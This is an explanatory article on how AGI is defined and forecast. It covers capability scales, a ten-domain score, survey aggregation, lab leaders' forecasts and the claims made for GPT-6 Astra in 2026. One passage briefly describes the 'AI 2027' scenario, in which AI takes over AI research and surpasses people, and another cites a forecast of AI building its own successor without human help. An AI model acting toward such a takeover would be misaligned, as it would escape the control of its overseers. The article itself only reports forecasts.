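In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that no single threshold for AGI was enough and proposed grading AI systems by level. Her colleagues included Shane Legg, who had suggested the term "artificial general intelligence".

The main scale in "Levels of AGI" compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Systems are also classed as narrow or general. "Levels of AGI" rated the 2023 version of ChatGPT as general but only Emerging. To count as Competent AGI, a system has to reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, but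 it does not need a body.

The second scale describes how much autonomy people give a system, from a tool that a person fully controls, through consultant, collaborator and expert, to an agent that acts by itself. Greater ability makes greater autonomy possible but does not require it. A hospital could buy a diagnostic system that outperforms 99% of doctors and use it only for advice. The risks would be different if the same system prescribed drugs unsupervised. A single date for AGI leaves out this choice, which the hospital and its regulator make.

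The grades are clearer than most definitions of AGI, and they let a forecaster say which level a date refers to. But the paper leaves the list of cognitive tasks to a future benchmark, and until researchers agree on one, the word "most" is as ambiguous here as it is in OpenAI's Charter.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of what such an adult can do from psychology.

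For over a century, psychologists have given people many different tests and looked for scores that rise and fall together. If people who do well at repeating strings of digits also tend to do well at repeating nonsense words, both tests probably draw on one ability. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern IQ tests, sorts the results into broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten of these for AI and made each worth 10% of a total score, with 100% meaning AGI.

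| Domain (10% each) | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, usage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Novel problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
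| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without making it up | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Simple tasks done quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

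Many of the questions are easy for people, such as what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. The framework leaves out physical skills and professional know-how, and the authors say it does not directly predict which jobs AI will automate. It is a specification rather than a fixed set of questions. Anyone can assess a new model by hand, which makes it harder for developers to train for the test but leaves more to the assessor's judgement.

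GPT-5's most striking score is its zero for long-term memory storage, the same as GPT-4's. A trained model's parameters stay fixed, so it doesn't learn from one conversation to the next. A new employee who is told where the stationery is kept, by contrast, will normally remember the next day. Developers can compensate by storing notes outside the model and feeding them back in. Hendrycks and colleagues tested each ability separately partly because, on a broad task, strength in one ability may mask weakness in another. The ARC-AGI-3 results illustrate this concern because software that preserved Astra's reasoning from move to move raised its score by 37 points, though this memory lasted only within a single game.

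On 19 August 2026 the project's website still listed only the scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 that Hendrycks and colleagues had first published. Models have changed a great deal since then, so GPT-5's 57% should not be treated as the level of AI at the end of 2026. We also can't predict later progress from these two scores. GPT-5 gained 30 points on GPT-4 in about two and a half years, but mostly in reasoning, mathematics and hearing, which gives us no way to estimate when a model will gain its first point for storing memories.

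### What an average hides

A system that scored 100% in nine of the ten domains and 0% in long-term memory storage would remember nothing it had learned at work the day before. Its average would still be 90%, which sounds close to AGI.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets strength in one domain make up for failure in another. One alternative is the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. One score in the example is zero, so the geometric mean is 0 however good the other nine are.

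Both of these belong to a family called generalised means. For scores *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ and an exponent *p*, the generalised mean is

((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) / 10)^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which gives low scores even more weight. Fourati calculated the mean for every *p* from −1 to 1 and averaged the results. GPT-5 gets 58% at *p* = 1 (his version of the scores is a point higher than the original), 50% at *p* = 0.5, 16% at *p* = 0, and almost 0% at −0.5 or below. Its overall score is 24%, and GPT-4's is 7%.

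The objection to the plain average is sound, but the replacement has problems too. Negative exponents do not work with a score of exactly zero, so Fourati replaces every zero with one in a million. He chose a number small enough not to disturb the domain scores, but taking a tenth root makes small numbers much larger. In the example above, the geometric mean becomes 25% instead of 0, and the full measure is about 38%. If he had used one in a thousand, the geometric mean would be 50%. GPT-5's 16% would also be 0 without this substitution, so the 24% is less exact than it looks.

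Fourati also points out that versions of GPT-5 scored 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because there is no reason to expect the percentage of puzzles solved to equal a percentage of general intelligence, and GPT-6 models have since reached 95% on the same puzzles.

A deeper difficulty is that some gaps in ability matter much more than others. The geometric mean would give a deaf adult who scored zero for auditory processing a general intelligence of zero, which is absurd. Someone who could form no new memories, however, would struggle in almost any job. Equal weights treat these two gaps alike, and so does a formula that penalizes every gap. A better measure would have to reflect which abilities the others depend on, and nobody knows this yet for AI systems. In people, as Fourati notes, good scores tend to go together, so a psychologist can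 infer a lot from a short test. That inference may fail for an AI model, which may be able to do calculus but unable to learn a colleague's name.

Researchers call such profiles "jagged", and the models of late 2026 still have them. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that in November the testing firm Artificial Analysis had nine language models control a simulated humanoid robot, with five practice runs at each task. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 71 points out of 100, and mastered a toy piano and an abacus. All nine models steered the robot through a warehouse without a mistake, but none got any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they placed five dishes in total. The controls may be partly responsible, since in a separate experiment with real robotic arms, better control software doubled GPT-6 Astra's success rate at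 standing bottles upright.

### The announcements of September 2026

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more hedged claim than the headlines suggested. He told reporters that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to GPT-6 Astra. He personally believed that OpenAI had achieved AGI, but left users to decide, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He was particularly impressed by how fast the model works through forms, spreadsheets and web pages. A few days later Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, wrote simply that AGI had arrived.

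Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

The main evidence cited for AGI was Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3. In its launch announcement, OpenAI quoted Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that Astra had effectively reached human parity "on the benchmark". His claim was limited to that benchmark, which consists of games with fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize called Astra a step change but said in the same report that it was not claiming the model was AGI. It had warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

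Results from independent tests were more mixed than OpenAI's own. TNW reports that on the Intelligence Index, a composite by Artificial Analysis, Astra only equalled the model it replaced and trailed Anthropic's Fable 5.1 by five points. Astra did better at long pieces of office work and worse on a benchmark that weights tasks by their economic value. OpenAI also altered five figures in its announcement after publication. The reported rate of false statements went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, call rerunning tests until the score improves "benchmaxxing". Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI replied that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, and that companies should say what they changed.

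A week after the launch, AGI Society compared Astra's results with a list of tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. The list includes Turing's imitation game, the coffee test, in which a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and the employment test, in which it has to do ordinary jobs. The society found evidence on several dimensions of intelligence but none on others, because nobody had tested Astra on them. For the imitation game, it had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models.

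It also separated Astra's achievements from OpenAI's. Shortly after the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the solution, and Astra had helped to check it. The solution is some evidence of what OpenAI can build, but it cannot count towards Astra's generality.

One proposal on the society's list has an explicit pass mark, which gives the two sides something to check. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had chosen ten very different tasks and agreed that success at eight of them would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus pointed to these tasks in his reply to Huang.

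Other sceptics doubted that any test could settle the question. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures the ability to reason about new problems, which is only one part of intelligence, and that there will probably never be a single test for all of it. He was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. The laundry example suggests he is right. But he was disputing the idea that Astra matches *all* human abilities, and several definitions of AGI require only most of them, so failing at a few simple tasks would not by itself rule out AGI under those definitions.

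Rebecca Johnson, of the University of Sydney, went further. She does not believe that Astra is AGI, because there is no stable definition to judge it by. This is a good reason to reject Huang's flat statement but a weaker reason to conclude that he is wrong, since without a definition the claim that Astra is not AGI has no meaning either. We can still consider the definitions one at a time.

### Which definitions does the evidence meet?

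The verdicts below are for GPT-6 Astra and its closest rivals at the end of 2026.

| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging AGI (DeepMind) | Met | ChatGPT already qualified in 2023 |
| Competent AGI (DeepMind) | Untested | No agreed list of cognitive tasks |
| Learning any skill as efficiently as people (ARC Prize) | Partly tested | Met for actions in ARC-AGI-3; other skills and costs remain |
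| 100% on the ten domains (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Open | GPT-5 failed with 57%; the project's website listed no later model in August |
| OpenAI's Charter | Untested | No comparison with people across most valuable work |
| HLMI (AI Impacts) and FAOL | Failed | Machines cannot yet do every physical task, let alone more cheaply |
| Metaculus' two questions | Not shown | One system has to pass all four tests, including an Atari game or a model car |

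OpenAI has a benchmark for its own definition of AGI, GDPval, which compares AI with professionals on samples of their work. Surprisingly, the company reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, as EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes. In November it reported a figure from a new version of the test. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points more than its predecessor, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). That figure compares two OpenAI models on projects in consulting, finance and design, and doesn't measure whether either outperforms people at most work.

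Brockman's claim is easiest to defend if he meant something like DeepMind's Competent AGI. A model that learns unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people do, and solves research-level mathematics, may well match the median skilled adult at most tasks done on a computer. It is less clear whether the model can retain what it learns. That matters because DeepMind's level includes learning new skills, and a worker who has to relearn the job from notes each morning has arguably not learned it. Anyone with access to the model could test its retention with the memory tasks Hendrycks and colleagues have already written.

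## When is AGI expected, and how have earlier predictions fared?

Most forecasts from 2026 date AGI between 2028 and 2050. Heads of AI laboratories and users of forecasting websites tend to favour the early part of that range, while academic researchers and experienced forecasters tend to favour the late part. Answers to one survey question give a date of 2098. Many earlier predictions of AGI failed, but that record is weaker evidence against current forecasts than it first appears.

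### What AI researchers expect

Katja Grace has led the best-known survey of AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, as she explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Her team invites people who have recently published in leading AI conferences and journals. In 2022, 738 of them replied. In 2023, the team expanded the survey from two publication venues to six and received 2,778 replies, from 15% of those contacted. In December 2024, it sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The team did not publish those results until September 2026.

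In these surveys, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061 in the first survey, by 2060 in 2022, by 2047 in 2023 and by 2042 in the latest. (Some accounts give 2059 for the 2022 survey because the team later made small corrections to its calculations.) The forecast date was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away at the end of 2024. Of that 27-year drop, eight years are due to the passage of time and 19 to changes in the forecast.

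The largest change came between 2022 and 2023, the year after the release of ChatGPT. Both surveys also asked about 32 narrower tasks, and the 50% dates for these moved surprisingly little. They came forward by one year on average, compared with thirteen years for HLMI, and the dates for eleven of the tasks moved later. Tasks that researchers already expected within a few years had little room to move earlier, which may explain part of the difference. But a general change of mood also seems to have affected the distant, abstract question about HLMI more than the specific ones.

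The respondents are not a representative sample of the field. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because these companies now publish less in the venues Grace's team recruits from. If those researchers share their employers' expectations, the survey dates are later than a fuller sample would give. Forecasts also differed by background. In 2023, respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI eleven years earlier than the others did. The newest results were already dated when published, because the researchers answered before any of the models that prompted the claims of September 2026 existed.

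### How one survey gave two dates 69 years apart

Respondents to the surveys also forecast full automation of labour (FAOL), which covers every occupation instead of every task. The combined forecast for FAOL was 2164 in the 2022 survey, 2116 in the 2023 survey and 2098 in the latest one. The 2023 survey's forecast for FAOL is 69 years later than its forecast for HLMI. Differences in wording and question order may have caused the gap, and the calculation that converts answers into a date magnifies it.

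No group of researchers ever agreed on 2116. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them received fixed probabilities and had to say in how many years the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half received fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and had to give the probability for each. Grace and colleagues then fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points and averaged the curves. If *F*₁(*t*) is the first respondent's probability that the machines are feasible by year *t*, the combined forecast of *n* respondents is

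*F*(*t*) = (*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)) / *n*

and the published date is the year in which *F*(*t*) reaches 50%. This is often called a median, but it is not the middle answer that people gave. Both the fitting and the averaging require judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

In an extreme case, averaging forecasts can let one person's answer move the published date by decades. Suppose that five researchers are certain AGI will arrive in exactly 30 years, and five others are certain it will take 100. The combined probability reaches 50% in year 30, which becomes the published date. If one of the first five switches to 100 years, the combined probability stays at 40% until year 100, and the published date becomes 70 years later.

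Real answers are more spread out, but the FAOL curve is flat enough for something similar to happen. In 2023 the combined probability of HLMI rose from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, an average of two percentage points a year. For FAOL it rose from 10% in 2037 to 50% in 2116, about half a point a year. At the FAOL rate, a difference of ten percentage points corresponds to about twenty years. The two forecasts are only ten years apart at the 10% mark, but 69 years apart at the 50% mark.

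Some of the later part of the curve is also extrapolation. If a respondent was given fixed years and put the chance of FAOL within 50 years at 30%, the date for a 50% chance comes from the fitted curve rather than from the respondent.

None of this explains why the FAOL curve is so much flatter. Different respondents answered the two questions, so nobody had to notice the conflict between the answers. The occupations that the FAOL group named as likely to be among the last to be fully automated fell most often into the category "Computer and Mathematical", which includes their own. People may be slow to accept that machines will ever do all of a job they know well.

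The question format affects forecasts even when the definition is identical. In the 2023 survey, the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 17 years away among people asked to name the year for a given probability, and 34 years away among those asked to give the probability for a given year. One possible reason is that naming a year for a 90% chance requires accepting that such a year exists. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they weight both equally. The headline date of 2047 therefore combines the answers of two similar groups, whose separate dates would have been about 2040 and 2057.

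Question wording also affects estimates by people outside AI research. In a 2023 experiment cited by Grace and colleagues, college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was put. Changes between surveys are somewhat more reliable than the dates themselves, because the team kept the wording the same. Both the HLMI and FAOL forecasts moved to earlier dates in 2023 and again in 2024.

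### A panel that answered in two steps

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions, about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Panellists first gave the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. They then said when they expected that agreement, assuming it happens.

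The institute's threshold, the 90th-percentile professional, applies to at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation. The system also has to be on sale, and to cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. (A footnote in the institute's article describes a stricter standard, better than "top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks.)

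The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree before 2100. Assuming that it does, the median year was 2050. Newspapers could easily report this as "experts expect AGI by 2050", but 2050 is the halfway point only within the 80% of cases where AGI arrives this century. The overall chance by 2050 is roughly

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

or 40%. The same sum gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, the years that the experts chose for a 25% and a 75% conditional chance. The overall forecast therefore reaches 50% at some point in the late 2050s. These are approximations, because multiplying two medians does not give exactly the median of everyone's own products. For superforecasters, who also gave 80% but a median year of 2047, the chance is about 40% by 2047.

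The question's requirement for expert agreement also adds a delay. A machine could meet the definition several years before half of a panel agreed that it had, especially if some experts remained as unconvinced as the sceptics who rejected the claims about GPT-6 Astra.

### Websites and laboratory heads

Forecasts on Metaculus have shifted much further toward the present. Sarma and colleagues report that the estimates for both of its AGI questions, including the one that requires a robot, had fallen from about fifty years away to about five by 2025. In late July 2026, the site's median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", each based on roughly 1,800 to 1,900 forecasters.

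A small poll in October 2026 produced early dates for a definition much broader than Metaculus' sets of four tests. The news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. According to Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% said that such AI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. The median answer was therefore about 2029 to 2031. These three groups make up 66% of respondents, but 52.4% of all respondents said that reaching AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18% must therefore believe both that a breakthrough is necessary and that AGI already exists or is at most five years away. They may expect the breakthrough soon. With so few respondents,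 the poll is better evidence that opinions differ than of how common each one is.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, shortened his AGI estimate by several years in less than a year, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In December 2025 he thought AGI might be five to ten years away. By May 2026 he was suggesting about 2030, possibly sooner, and in October he told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* that it was two to three years away, which moved the far end of his range from 2035 to 2029. He attributes the change to progress on agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. In April he had named continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems. Hassabis also acknowledged that he had chosen some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously, so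 his statements are partly advocacy.

His co-founder Shane Legg has hardly changed his forecast. In The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he gives a 50% chance by 2028 of an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects "full AGI", which would include feats such as devising new scientific theories, three to six years after that. Legg named 2028 as his average expected date on his blog in 2011, long before large language models existed, so the forecast cannot be a reaction to the latest product. However, a laboratory's leaders do have commercial reasons to sound confident.

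Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a narrower forecast in May 2026, giving a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 there will be an AI system able to build its own successor without human help. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts his forecast with one from August 2025, in which experts and superforecasters gave an 8% to 20% chance that growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. A system could build its successor without this growth tripling, but people who thought such a system likely would probably have given the tripling a higher chance.

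| Forecaster | When asked | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2022 | HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply | 50% by 2060 |
| AI researchers | 2022 | FAOL: every occupation, better and more cheaply | 50% by 2164 |
| AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | HLMI | 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | FAOL | 50% by 2116 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | HLMI | 50% by 2042 |
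| AI researchers | December 2024 | FAOL | 50% by 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Panel agrees that AI beats 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100; about 40% overall by then |
| Same panel, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | As above | 2047, if before 2100; about 40% overall by then |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI": four tests, including an Atari game | Median August 2028 |
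| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system": four tests, including a model car | Median October 2032 |
| Cybernews poll | October 2026 | Wide range of intellectual tasks at a well-trained person's level | Middle answer about 2029–2031 |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI that can build its own successor | 60% by end of 2028 |
| Legg | Late 2025 | "Minimal AGI": what most people can typically do | 50% by 2028 |
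| Hassabis | October 2026 | Human-level AI | 2028 or 2029 |

Definitions do not account for all of the spread, which evidently also depends on who is asked. HLMI should come later than the panel's AGI, because it is harder to achieve. It includes physical work and has to cost less than human labour. Yet the AI researchers dated it to 2042, before the panel's 2050.

### Predictions that have come due

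Confident predictions of when AGI will arrive are almost as old as the field. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, forty years after the prediction. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, predicted in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. *Life* magazine quoted him in 1970 as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away, but he later disputed the quotation.

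Simon and Minsky knew as much about AI as anyone alive, so their failed predictions show that experts at building a technology can still misjudge when it will arrive. They had watched early programs prove theorems in logic and assumed that the rest of intelligence would follow at a similar rate. But people repeat these predictions because they make good stories, and we can't judge how accurate predictions were on average from two famous mistakes.

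In *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined a collection of 257 published predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level machines. More than a third of these dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction, whatever year it was made. That is close enough to interest an audience but too far away for anyone to hold the predictor to it. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular suspicion that people predict AGI will arrive just in time to save their own lives.

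The study has serious limits. People who publish a date are probably more confident than those who don't, so the collection does not represent expert opinion. Armstrong and Sotala also had to turn vague remarks about machines of differing abilities into single years. Their most quoted finding, that experts and non-experts made similar predictions, was the result of a spreadsheet error, which Grace identified in 2016 and they acknowledged. The finding that predictions cluster about twenty years ahead still holds, and is a reason to be suspicious when anyone gives that answer without an argument.

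### Recent forecasts, too slow and too fast

Over the past five years, forecasters have instead often underestimated AI progress, most clearly in mathematics. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best score by June 2022 on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. They expected about 13%, but the actual score was 50%. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and AI experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Google DeepMind's system scored 35 points out of 42 in July 2025, enough for gold.

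In 2020 the AI researcher Christian Szegedy reasoned that computers should overtake people at proving theorems by 2030, since they had done so at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s. Mathematicians laughed because he was extrapolating from two points, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), which judges his estimate conservative. The AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 were much more cautious. They gave AI a 50% chance of proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals by 2045, and a 50% chance of solving long-standing open problems by 2050. If mathematicians confirm the solution to the fluid-flow problem that OpenAI proposed in September 2026, it will have come 24 years before the second date.

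About half of events should happen before the date by which forecasters gave them a 50% chance, so one early arrival does not refute a forecast. A long run of them would be stronger evidence against the forecasts, but these examples all concern mathematics and probably share a cause. Mathematical answers are unusually easy to check, which makes it easier to train a model on them, so progress in mathematics may have little bearing on progress in nursing or plumbing.

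More recently, forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would progress on longer software tasks. The research organisation METR measures a system's 80% time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the system completes 80% of the time. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest 80% horizon any system would reach by the end of the year. The best at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos. Nearly all the progress that the panel had expected to take about eight months had happened within weeks.

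By contrast, the best-known forecast of very fast progress has overestimated the pace. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes in detail a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon surpasses people at everything. In early 2026 the project graded its own predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. At that rate, which is still rapid, a step that the scenario places a year after publication would take about eighteen months.

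Even the people who wrote the scenario had not treated it as their central forecast. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, had a median date for AGI of around 2031, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* Readers can easily mistake a vivid story about one year for a prediction that this year is the most likely one, and critics who grade it that way are testing something slightly different from what its writers believe.

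### What the record can show

All failed predictions of AGI so far were too early, partly because of when we are judging them. If AGI has not arrived by 2026, a forecast that it would arrive by 1985 is wrong, but a forecast of 2060 cannot yet be judged. Nobody can show that a date was too late until AGI exists. We therefore cannot infer from the failures of Simon and Minsky whether forecasters in general lean early, and the same failures would be on record the day before AGI arrived.

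Forecasts are easier to assess when events repeat. A weather forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain, and a year of records is enough to check this. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts to calibrate against as one of the field's main weaknesses. AGI will arrive at most once, so a comparable record for AGI itself can't be built in advance.

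Even knowing whether AGI arrived by 2030 would be limited evidence of whose forecast was better. Take the two imaginary forecasters from earlier, Anna, who gives AGI a 10% chance by 2030, and Ben, who gives it 35%. If 2030 passes without AGI, Anna will have given that outcome a 90% chance and Ben 65%. Someone who had trusted them equally should then favour Anna by 90 to 65, a 58% probability that her forecast was better. If AGI does arrive by then, they should favour Ben by 35 to 10, or 78%. That is considerably stronger evidence, but it still leaves a 22% chance that Anna's forecast was better.

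Another way to judge forecasts before AGI arrives is to look at how they change. A forecaster who expects to move her date earlier next year should move it now, so her revisions should be about as likely to go one way as the other. The researchers' date for HLMI has moved earlier in every survey since the first, and Hassabis says that he is "updating nearer and nearer". This may mean that they react too slowly to new evidence, in which case their next dates will be earlier again. But there have been only four surveys, and a run of surprisingly good results would move even a perfect forecaster's date in one direction for a while.

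Scoring people on questions that resolve within a year or two may not show whose AGI forecasts to trust. In a survey that Epoch AI examined, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted 2025 about as accurately as people who expected it later, and the second group's slight advantage was not statistically significant. Lifland and Ege Erdil are among those who differ about the long run. Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued publicly that AGI is several decades away. Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about AGI, because they disagree about whether high scores will lead to wide effects on society.

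## How do forecasting models turn trends into dates?

Forecasters who use a model have to show how they reached a date, while survey respondents can give a year without explaining it. Most models of AI progress estimate how fast something measurable is growing, such as computing power or the length of task an AI system can finish, and then calculate when it will reach the level required for AGI or some nearby milestone. Forecasters can check the growth rate against data, but they have to guess the required level because nobody has yet seen a system that meets it.

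### Biological anchors

One way to guess the date is to look at the human brain, the only known example of general intelligence. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg pioneered this method, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, developed its most influential version, called "biological anchors", in 2020. In an interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra explained that she was forecasting transformative AI, which she measured by a tenfold acceleration in economic growth.

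The calculation has three steps, which are easier to follow with round numbers (these are illustrative, not Cotra's own). Suppose the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a person becomes a competent professional after about 10²⁴ operations. Machines learn less efficiently than people, so the second step multiplies this number by some factor. A factor of a million gives a training requirement, *R*, of 10³⁰ operations. The third step finds the first year *t* in which a developer can afford that much:

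*S*(*t*) × *P*(*t*) × *A*(*t*) ≥ *R*

Here *S* is the money a developer will spend on its largest training run, *P* is the number of operations a dollar buys, and *A* is how many times more efficient the training algorithms are than in 2020.

If the left side doubles every year, each factor of ten in *R* moves the date by 3.3 years. Choosing a thousand instead of a million in the second step would bring the date forward by ten years. Sarma and colleagues note that estimates of the brain's computation alone differ by orders of magnitude, and that modest changes to the biological inputs can shift the predicted date by decades.

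In 2020, Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI was around 2050. Two years later she moved it to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had lowered the bar for what would count as transformative, thought developers might be able to train such systems on short tasks, and had seen faster progress than she expected.

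We can now check some of her inputs. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that Cotra came close on spending and the price of compute, and so roughly foresaw the boom in data centres. But she was far off on algorithms, whose efficiency rose by about 200% a year rather than the 30% she estimated. Over five years, growth of 200% a year makes algorithms 243 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times at 30%.

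Cotra warned in the original report that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main input. Sarma and colleagues report that the method gives central dates around 2030 when analysts put in newer trends. But better data cannot test the method's basic assumption that a machine trained with the amount of compute the brain suggests is needed will be generally intelligent. Holden Karnofsky defended biological anchors in 2021 as a way to bound the date rather than pinpoint it, which seems about as much as the method can do.

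### METR's time horizons

METR's method measures what AI systems can do, without reference to the brain. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the time horizon, which is based on how long tasks take skilled people. A system with a two-hour horizon may take only ten minutes to finish a task that would take a person two hours.

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has only expert estimates. It then runs each AI system six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes people time *t*, the system's estimated chance of success is

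*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*β*)

where *H* is the 50% horizon and *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the chance is one half. A higher standard of reliability gives a much shorter horizon. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, according to figures that tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted on the forum LessWrong.

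Finally, METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates. Between 2019 and early 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. An exponential curve fitted those points much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a definite date.

To get a date from the trend, we need a starting point, a target and a doubling time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. A working month is about 167 hours. The number of doublings between them is

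log₂(167 / 12) ≈ 3.8

The doubling time is harder to choose. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated it at 89 days for models since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. Several later estimates were around four months.

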